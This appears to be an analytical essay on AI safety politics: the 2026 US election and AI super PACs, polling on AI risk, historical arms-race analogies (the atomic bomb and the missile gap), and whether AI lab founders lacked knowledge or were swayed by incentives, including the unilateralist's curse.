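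Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that industry groups did poorly and safety groups did very well. That is a mostly fair description of election night, but it is weak evidence that voters rewarded AI safety, because party affiliation explains the results much better.

Gage names nine candidates whom Public First supported and four whom Leading the Future supported outside safe seats. Party predicted their results better than network support did. Every Democrat among the 13 won, and every Republican lost except Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska. A prediction that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right about only eight of the 13. The two networks faced each other in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, who won, and Public First supported the Republican.

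It is also unclear how much the groups that attacked the industry's allies affected the results. Their 11 victories were over ten candidates, because both groups targeted Jon Husted in Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, so many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway.

Many of the advertisements weren't much of a test of opinion about AI either, because voters could like the message without endorsing anyone's view of AI regulation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) studied more than 300 online campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

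Ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, are better evidence because voters decide a specific question. The industry lost 40 of 41. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without thinking about human extinction.

Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the election. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters often misjudge their own reasons, though, and most would probably have chosen the same party anyway.

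### Do the warnings persuade people?

The evidence so far, though weak, suggests that warnings about AI have not mostly repelled people. If they had, there should be signs of it by now.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who knew least about the subject changed their views most, which is encouraging for campaigners because most voters know little about it. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried. The study apparently had no comparison group, and the change in opinion may not last more than a few weeks.

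National polls are more representative, but they can't show what caused people's views. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a September 2026 survey of 2,140 Americans. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar numbers in both parties.

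The 22-point gap between the parties is substantial, but it is far from polarisation in which most of one party rejects what most of the other believes. NOTUS cites an earlier Pew poll in which Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about the growing use of AI. The gap may have opened since then, or people may answer differently when the question is about speed. Neither party has yet established itself as the one to trust on AI, since 39% of Americans trust neither to handle it well.

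Politicians could still divide the campaigns' supporters. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races had run ads against tech companies or data centres. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. However, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash that unites the left-wing senator with Trump's former strategist.

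Safety campaigners can't take much credit for this broad concern. One of the voters Ortutay and Sanders interviewed was a truck driver whose main fear, losing his job to self-driving trucks, did not depend on any open letter.

### Which harms have appeared

The prediction that has most clearly come true is that an organised counter-movement would form, but it would probably have formed without the safety campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) compares the AI industry's political spending with that of crypto, oil and drug companies, which all started lobbying for reasons unrelated to warnings about superintelligence. Safety advocates may have caused Leading the Future to form a year or so earlier and given it targets such as Bores. The industry's spending has achieved little so far, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly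 not working.

The campaigns do not seem to have hurt advocates' credibility with the public. The pause letter probably made some lawmakers and researchers take advocates less seriously for a while, but most Americans now agree with the advocates' central demand for human control. Anthropic has created a subtler problem by giving $40 million to Public First's allied nonprofit. Anthropic doesn't allow the group to spend this money on elections, but opponents can still present safety rules as a way for one company to hurt its competitors. Campaign Legal Center already counts Anthropic's donations as part of the industry's bid for influence.

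There is no good way to measure hype yet. Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI before the pause letter appeared, and investors could try ChatGPT themselves. The effect on governments is harder to judge. Schumer's guidance and Trump's comments about China might mean that the warnings had made officials more eager for America to win the race, but one would expect the same from politicians who had only noticed that AI was valuable.

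The campaigns' effect on the race is also uncertain. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data centre capacity, according to Hashim. If that happened, local anger about data centres would have slowed AI more than the pause letter did. But some of the construction might move to countries where safety advocates have less influence.

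Whether the public campaigns helped or backfired depends mostly on what Congress does in 2027. Hashim expects it to pass tough safety standards, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign them. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think the new majority is likely to divide because its members won with very different politics. A strong law would make the campaigns one of the safety movement's biggest successes. But Congress could also pass weak national rules that override state laws such as SB 53. If it did so mainly because state safety bills had provoked the industry into demanding such rules, the campaigns would have backfired.

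## The atomic bomb and the missile gap: misjudged rivals

The people who helped start the race to build AGI are hard to judge while its outcome is unknown, but historians can now check what both sides were doing in two older races. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield presents these races as warnings to people who fear AI. Physicists wanted an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one. In the late 1950s, American analysts wanted more long-range missiles because they thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. Both groups greatly overestimated their rival. Belfield argues that their efforts mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

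### Szilard and the German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard left Germany when Hitler took power. In September 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which one neutron triggers a reaction that releases several more, each of which can trigger another. He knew of no reaction that worked this way, but took out a secret patent on the idea in 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard was trying to interest the British military, which took no notice (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

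In December 1938, chemists in Germany carried out the experiments that revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Szilard saw at once that this might be the reaction he needed. According to The New York Review of Books, Allied scientists had good reasons to think Germany was ahead.

Szilard first tried to slow everyone down by asking physicists not to publish on chain reactions. Americans, Britons and Danes agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a measurement of how many neutrons fission releases. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, who concluded that Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. She thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project a little, though it fell far behind for other reasons.

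Szilard also tried to speed up his own side. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that nuclear weapons were feasible. Popular histories treat this letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Altman and Hassabis both later took the project as a model for AI.

The letter probably mattered much less than that. Roosevelt set up a committee, which got its first funding, $6,000, in February 1940, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. By 1941 American scientists had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort during the war. A British group, the MAUD Committee, changed their minds. Its report found that a large enough piece of purified uranium could explode, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The chairman of the American committee didn't pass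 the report on, so a visitor from Britain had to persuade Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and the project moved into production late in 1942.

Wellerstein doubts the bomb would have come any later without the letter. He admits he puts this more strongly than most historians do, but Grace's study also found that Roosevelt's committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration. Szilard is therefore a poor example of one worried person starting a race. People can easily give a single memorable act too much credit, as with Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel.

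Fear of Germany still mattered a great deal through the MAUD report, which built on calculations by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, they too worried that Germany might already be working on a bomb, and they recommended building one as a counter-threat.

Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. At its peak the project took 0.4% of American GDP, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union caught up by 1949 only with the help of extensive spying. A decade seems rather high, because physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939 and the Cold War would have given both sides a reason to pay for a bomb. But even a few years' delay might have mattered, because Stalin died in 1953 and Belfield suggests his successors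 might have been more willing to accept international control.

### What a good spy would have been worth

In June 1942 Germany decided not to attempt a bomb. Its physicists thought building one would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Roosevelt had approved the American effort eight months earlier, before there was any German decision for spies to report. But the Americans had not yet begun production, so reliable news of the decision in the second half of 1942 would have reached them before they had spent most of the money.

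Historians disagree about when the Allies learned the truth. Preston (2017) writes that they didn't know until shortly before Germany surrendered. According to FAS (1994), British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 but made no great effort to tell the Americans, who didn't accept what they were told. A conference abstract, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, discusses a claim that the spy Paul Rosbaud had already told Britain of the German decision, but the evidence for this is thin. Listening to German physicists might not have helped much. Bernstein and Cassidy write that the captured physicists believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima.

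An invented example shows how much the information could have been worth. Suppose the harm would be 100 if only Hitler had the bomb and 10 if America hurried to build it, and that an American bomb would prevent the worse outcome. If the chance of a German bomb is 30%, holding back has an expected harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so it is better to go ahead and accept the harm of 10. If a perfectly reliable spy could first report whether Germany was building a bomb, America would build one only if Germany was, and the expected harm would fall from 10 to 0.3 × 10 = 3. The spy's report is therefore worth 7, even though going ahead was the right decision without it.

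One reader accused Belfield of hindsight in his essay, since a murderous dictatorship really might have got the bomb first. Belfield accepted that the physicists' early choices were defensible, but replied that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would have been useful.

### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the bomb at Los Alamos as part of the British team. He had doubted for some time that the Germans could finish first, but he recalls in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) that he feared they might find a shortcut. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb long before, and he asked to leave.

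The security service produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying. He showed that much of it was invented, but the service's chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, no other scientist left the project for moral reasons.

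In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explains why other scientists stayed. Many wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

The hope of ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to keep working on the bomb, and scientists who accepted it weren't simply ignoring the news about Germany. But it was a new purpose, adopted when the bomb was nearly ready. When scientists had joined only to deter Hitler and stayed out of curiosity or ambition, that looks much more like a failure of incentives than of knowledge.

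Szilard stayed as well. In July 1945 he and about 70 others signed a petition to limit the bomb's use against Japan. Many people at the Oak Ridge laboratory were willing to sign it until the military stopped it as a security risk, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Belfield adds that Secretary of State James Byrnes kept it from reaching President Truman.

### The missile gap

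In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear weapon to America. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American planners feared that the Soviets would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy America's bombers on the ground in a surprise attack, leaving the country unable to strike back.

Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, in the summer of 1958. He worked 70-hour weeks on preventing such an attack. He turned down RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. Belfield has heard people who work on AI risk say the same about pensions.

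The table shows how estimates of the Soviet force fell. The figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a September 1961 memo in the US State Department's records, and that month's new joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (US State Department, 1961).

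| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | CIA 100, Air Force 500 |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Present | 10–25, with the Air Force dissenting at about 50 |

Ellsberg told The Real News that in August 1961 the head of America's bomber and missile forces believed the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs. America had about 40. A month later, someone at the Pentagon told Ellsberg, who didn't have the necessary clearance, that satellites had found four Soviet ICBMs. He couldn't tell his colleagues at RAND without putting everyone's access at risk.

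Four may well be the true number, since Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Soviets deployed their first ICBM at only one operational site. But the agencies were less certain than Ellsberg remembers. Their range of 10–25 launchers allowed for sites they hadn't found.

Analysts had taken four years to get that close because they had to examine almost every plausible location before they could say that there were hardly any missile sites, whereas one photograph could show that a site existed. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing.

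Many people stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap. Khrushchev told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, made much lower estimates, and Ellsberg heard Air Force colleagues call those estimates treasonous.

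Ellsberg took the new figure to mean that the Soviets had passed up their best chance to disarm America, so he thought they couldn't be bent on conquest as Hitler had been. The intelligence agencies thought instead that the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to build in quantity and that the leadership was waiting for a better one. They still thought the leadership wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and forecast 75–125 by mid-1963. A later estimate in State Department records put the number at 105–120 in October 1963.

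By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified paper published by The Black Vault. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that analysts in the 1960s often estimated too low because they didn't see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match America's missiles. So the Soviet Union did become a real rival, though late, and the American build-up probably gave it a reason to build faster.

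### How far the build-up changed

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, drafted his missile plan in the same month as the new estimate. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967, while the Air Force wanted 2,600. He argued that the extra weapons the services wanted would cost about $10 billion over five years and destroy few additional targets.

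The White House aide Carl Kaysen recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and his colleagues considered even McNamara's planned missile numbers "at least twice too high", partly because the Soviet force was so small. They thought 500 or 600 missiles might be enough. Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* confirms that several of the president's staff thought the programme was too big. Kennedy followed McNamara's recommendation anyway. According to Smith's *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, Kaysen was comparing 950 Minutemen with a plan for 1,200 by November 1963.

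Kaysen attributed the decision partly to politics, since Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and the Air Force still rejected the lower estimates. Ellsberg says McNamara could justify only about 400 missiles but thought Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. Ellsberg also cites Raymond Garthoff, who took part in an official review of the new estimates. The group asked whether America's planned forces were still adequate, but nobody asked whether they might be too large.

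The new information must have made it harder to argue for 2,600 missiles, but the plan remained far larger than the original fear would have justified once corrected for the facts.

It also had a more alarming use. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kaysen and a Pentagon official sketched a limited American first strike. They thought it might work partly because there were so few Soviet missiles to hit. Kaysen insisted they never thought carrying it out was a good idea. Still, accurate news that a rival is weak can tempt people to attack as well as reassure them.

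### Where the comparison with AI fails

Belfield worries mainly that someone might persuade the US government to spend 0.4% of GDP, about $84 billion a year when he wrote, on racing a Chinese AGI project that doesn't exist. He recommends first checking whether there is a rival project, for example by tracking computing power, government spending and top researchers who suddenly stop publishing. He also mentions that Americans underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting its bomb to take about a decade when it took four years, and he doesn't claim that people usually overestimate their rivals.

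The comparison fits the AI labs less well. DeepMind really was trying to build AGI when OpenAI's founders decided to compete with it, though they may have misjudged how close DeepMind was to succeeding. The false rumour in 2022 that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, which reportedly led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, is much more like the missile gap.

A rival's AI capabilities are also harder to assess than its missiles. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside it, and a good idea can improve a model without any new buildings. Labs can learn a good deal from their competitors' public releases, though, so a lab probably knows more about its rivals than RAND knew about the Soviet Union in 1958.

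The dangers also differ, because a country could hope to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb by building its own, but building an uncontrollable AI first would not deter anything.

Stopping may be harder for a company than it was for the Manhattan Project, whose only customer could have ended it with an order. A lab that learned its rivals were years behind would still have investors and paying users, so it might not change its plans. But AI researchers can usually say publicly why they are resigning, which Rotblat couldn't, and they can threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did to get Altman back.

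## Did the founders lack knowledge, or did incentives override it?

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed, even after Germany surrendered. So besides asking whether the founders of the AI labs could have known more, we have to ask whether they would have acted on what they learned.

The table compares the cases on four questions: whether anyone had put the main objection in writing before the decision, whether the people deciding had read or heard it, whether they changed course once evidence supported it, and whether they could gain by ignoring it. More study would probably have helped people who had never come across the objection and who changed course once they did, but it would have done much less for people who knew the objection, stood to gain and carried on.

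| Decision | Main objection | In writing first? | Had they read or heard it? | Did they change course? | Could they gain by ignoring it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | A superintelligence might not be good | Unclear | Yes | Yes, by 2002 | A little status |
| DeepMind, 2010 | Safety should come before AGI | Yes, in 2008 | Legg had | Partly, by seeking independence from Google | Yes |
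| OpenAI, 2015 | Competing projects neglect safety | Yes, in 2014 | Yes | No, they sped up | Yes |
| Grant to OpenAI, 2017 | It would endorse a race and buy little control | Only afterwards | Not in time | Later directors tried in 2023 and lost | Some influence |
| Human feedback, 2017 | It would make AI easier to sell | Apparently not | Christiano had by about 2021 | OpenAI didn't | The company could |
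| Anthropic, 2021 | Another lab would speed up the race | Yes, about OpenAI in 2017 | Very likely | No, and it dropped its general duty to pause | Yes |
| Public campaigns, from 2023 | They would provoke the industry | Unclear | Probably | Too early to say | Not much |
| American atomic bomb, 1941 | Germany might not be close | Apparently not | Not at the time | One scientist left | Careers, and an end to the war with Japan |
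| American missiles, 1961 | The Soviets had few missiles | Yes | Yes | Partly, with 1,000 missiles and not 2,600 | Yes |

The clearest reversals came from people with little to lose. Yudkowsky's institute had no product, and Rotblat gave up one job. When a lot of money or power was at stake, people mostly adjusted their plans and kept going, which suggests that incentives overrode what they knew.

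The table is a little unfair to the founders, though. Someone can read an objection and sincerely disagree with it, as Shane Legg did. These objections also stand out now because events have given them some support. Musk also warned in writing that OpenAI had no chance against Google, and that warning turned out to be wrong.

### The case that the founders didn't know enough

The founders knew that AGI could be dangerous, but they didn't know how a second lab would develop, and in 2015 hardly anyone could have told them.

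The founders badly underestimated how much money they would need. In November 2015 Musk told Greg Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing $1 billion. Less than two years later, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought a single data centre would cost $100 million. At the end of 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it said it had needed to grow much faster than its founders had planned.

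Experts outside OpenAI weren't much better at predicting this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Could anything but profit steer artificial intelligence* reports testimony by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims when the company was deciding whether to invest. Anyone studying strategy in 2015 would have had to predict better than they did. A successful study would have shown the founders that a charity funded by donations couldn't keep up with Google. They would then have had to choose between a company with investors and no frontier lab at all, and some of them might have chosen differently.

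The founders also misjudged where power would lie. In September 2017, during the argument over who would control OpenAI, Musk told Sutskever that boards of sensible people almost never have a "real hardcore battle" decided by one vote. Musk had also told the others that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, thinking that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual. Six years later the board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote, and the staff got him back by threatening to leave. Musk had been wrong about boards and Sutskever had been wrong about the power of leaving, even though both had thought hard about the subject.

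The founders' picture of DeepMind may also have been inaccurate. Musk wrote in February 2016 that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is sensible advice for most companies, but if the main danger is a race, overestimating a rival can intensify it, as happened when the US overestimated the Soviet missile arsenal in the late 1950s and expanded its own.

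The founders also seem to have meant what they said about safety. In the email that ended the talks with Musk, Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if working with him required it. They refused only to let him end up with sole control of AGI. People who cared mainly about getting rich would be unlikely to offer those terms.

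All this explains the 2015 decision much better than the later ones. By summer 2017 the founders expected to need billions and could see that control would be a problem. OpenAI still had no shareholders and could have become a small institute for safety research.

There might even have been money for that. Shivon Zilis, who was working with both Musk and OpenAI, reported a conversation that September in which Altman said Holden Karnofsky was annoyed by the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky hadn't committed to anything. That was far too little to beat Google, but it would have paid for a lot of safety research.

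### The case that incentives decided

The New York Times described a paradox at the centre of the competition. The people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it, because they believe only they can keep it from endangering the world. Cade Metz, one of the reporters, says more bluntly in Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines* that ambition, ego and a desire for influence lie behind the founders' reasoning that if someone is going to build powerful AI, it should be them.

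Musk and Altman didn't trust Google with AGI, so they started OpenAI. Dario Amodei's group fell out with Altman and started Anthropic. Musk came to distrust OpenAI and started xAI. They may all have had good reasons for their distrust, but it is suspicious that they always responded by starting their own lab. An impartial person should sometimes conclude that somebody else's lab deserves the money and the talent. Hassabis had hoped to put the best researchers on one team, but a LessWrong reviewer thinks the egos in the field made that impossible (*Book review*).

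Some people, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, backed other people's labs. They don't appear in the pattern because they didn't found labs themselves. If a hundred people considered starting a lab and 95 left it to others, the remaining five would still all have concluded that they should start one themselves. So the pattern is weaker evidence of ego than it first seems.

The emails are more direct evidence that the founders knew about the objections. The unnamed person who warned Musk in January 2016 that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world was Demis Hassabis, according to a trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Musk and Sutskever agreed on an answer within an hour.

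That isn't much time for an objection that Sutskever largely accepted. But Hassabis wrote three weeks after the launch, and he objected to giving the technology away, not to the existence of a second lab. He was also their main competitor, so it was reasonable to wonder whether he called the plan dangerous just because he didn't want them to carry it out. This made him one of the easiest people to discount, even though he was the best placed to warn them.

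Money probably played a part too. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. But Musk's lawyers picked out the journal entry, and a person can wonder how to get rich without letting the answer decide everything. The journal also contains Brockman's reservations about giving up the nonprofit structure. Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reports that he defended them to the jury and testified that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Brockman also offered to give up his equity in 2017. That offer and his interest in getting rich could both have been sincere, since most people have mixed motives.

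### How status keeps people from seeing risks

Wei Dai's *Managing risks while trying to do good* (2024) offers an explanation that fits mixed motives well. People award status to altruists for trying to do good, long before anyone can see the results. There isn't a good alternative, because altruists need encouragement and influence while they work. But someone who cares about that status wants to appear to do good as well as to do it, and these aims conflict when a project might cause serious harm. Fully admitting the risk often means admitting that the project does less good, on average, than it appears to. So altruists have a reason to hide or play down such risks, from other people and perhaps from themselves.

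Suppose a new lab has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the founder can believe that the chance of harm is only 10%, the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The founder now seems to be doing twice as much good, without having lied.

On this account, founders can lack knowledge because of their incentives. In OpenAI's emails, for example, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had kept several important concerns to themselves because they feared harming the relationship or losing the two men as partners. They said they had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug". Another report on the control problem wouldn't have helped them much at that point, because they already had the concerns and needed a reason to voice them.

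Wei Dai doesn't name any cases, so the account is more a plausible guess than a finding. It also fits poorly with the fact that Musk, Altman and Amodei all gained attention by talking about the dangers of AI. The claim is more plausible if it is about a person's own project, since someone can earn respect by warning about AI in general while playing down what their own lab adds to the danger. Anthropic fits this only partly, because it publicly admitted that its work might add to the danger.

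Wei Dai suggests that altruists regularly ask themselves and others which risks they are overlooking, and that organisations put someone in charge of managing risk. Communities could also reward people who take risks seriously. Wei Dai warns that this could produce "risk management theater", since outsiders can't easily tell real caution from a show of it. A reader added that people who publicly look for flaws in their own project tend to regret it. Because few others do the same, readers conclude that the project is unusually risky, even if it has only been examined more closely than most.

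Wei Dai wrote an example of someone dodging a question about risk, then deleted it. The person was probably already trying to make their organisation more careful, and Wei Dai didn't want to damage the relationship. The decision was considerate, but it also shows how hard it is to hold people you know to account.

Scott Alexander described the wider problem in an essay for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). He asked his audience to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace would do "fossil fuel safety", and they would all go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI safety already worked like this, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

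People at the labs can answer that making AI safe is part of building it, just as stopping aeroplanes from crashing is part of building them. But many people in AI safety think that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe, and that the best hope is to delay it. Alexander suggests it might make sense for them to be a little colder towards friends who take jobs advancing AI capabilities, or to campaign for burdensome regulation.

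A shared social world makes it easy to move from worrying about AI to building it, though it can also restrain people. Amodei and Paul Christiano could advise Open Philanthropy, work at OpenAI and share a house with Karnofsky, and this wouldn't have seemed like changing sides. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that money and prestige reward capabilities research so heavily that people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. A researcher on DeepMind's alignment team disagreed, at least about safety researchers. The researcher felt very little pull from those rewards, and thought that social pressure to work on safety and discomfort at adding to the danger mattered more to many colleagues.

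That reply is believable for someone choosing a research topic. It is less reassuring about founders and executives, who decide how fast the whole lab moves and answer to investors. The comparison with oil is also limited, because Greenpeace doesn't think the world would be safer if it owned the largest oil company, while many people at the AI labs think something like that about their own companies. Being treated coldly by their friends wouldn't show that they were wrong, and outside researchers could lose some of the access they now have.

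### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nobody were selfish and most people judged correctly, someone might still start a harmful lab. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups that could each take the same step alone, with effects on everyone. Each group wants only the common good and makes its own estimate of whether the step would help. If the step is harmful, it takes only one group that wrongly thinks otherwise. When each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of making that mistake, and their errors are independent,

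chance that at least one group acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also mention Rotblat, who saw in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors write that this triggered the British bomb project, but that probably gives Rotblat too much credit, given the part Frisch and Peierls played.

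The paper also calculates how much caution would help. Suppose a harmful step has a true value of −1, and each group's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has a 16% chance of thinking the step is good. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The paper finds that, under its assumptions, four groups do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1. The chance of the harmful step then falls to about 9%. A good step with a true value of +1 would still happen about 94% of the time, because only one group has to estimate its value above 1.

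A group should be cautious about being the only one to act. If three other groups could have founded a careful new AI lab and didn't, they may have seen a problem with the idea.

The curse seems to explain part of the history of the labs. The founders were unusually hopeful. In 2018, for example, Brockman was confident that OpenAI would broadly solve safety within three years. But their errors weren't independent, because they knew one another and had read the same books. If all ten groups in the first example always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful step would stay at 10%. The founders also didn't care only about the common good. If money and status raise each group's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten independent groups acts rises from 65% to 89%. This is partly why *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* sets such a high bar for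 capabilities research, which pays well and can be done by any group alone.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that groups share their evidence before deciding, or vote and follow the result even if they disagree ("comply in action, defy in thought"). If a vote isn't possible, each group can ask itself how one would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

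It is unclear who should vote on AI. A vote among those able to build it would exclude anyone who had given up that ability because they thought building it was wrong. The Singularity Institute planned to write an AGI but stopped, so it would have had no vote, while the labs that carried on would have had one. A vote to pause could also fail, because any one lab could break the agreement. If ten labs each independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the pause would fail about 65% of the time. One physicist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was enough to defeat Leo Szilard's attempt to keep chain reactions secret.

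The main objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might not have improved the past, because dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now call progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the missile gap at RAND, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to argue that people should welcome unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer the historical objection by suggesting that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower point that the curse isn't a flaw in everyone who can act alone.

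History is only limited reassurance about AI labs. Other people can usually ignore a maverick's bad theory, but a lab is much harder to undo once it has investors, thousands of employees and competitors who have sped up in response. Someone starting a lab should therefore worry more than Ellsberg about being the only person who thinks it is a good idea.

### What each diagnosis calls for

The balance between these causes probably shifted over time. When OpenAI began, its founders lacked a lot of important knowledge and were more optimistic than most people who shared their fears. By 2019 they knew much more but also had far more to lose by stopping. Amodei's group knew even more in 2021, and had a rival to beat and a chance to run things themselves.

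If ignorance is the problem, the answer is to study before acting. The most useful questions in 2015 would have been fairly mundane, such as what the nonprofit would do if it needed ten times as much money, or who would really be in charge if the staff and the board disagreed. More research on whether superintelligence is dangerous would have added little to what the founders already believed.

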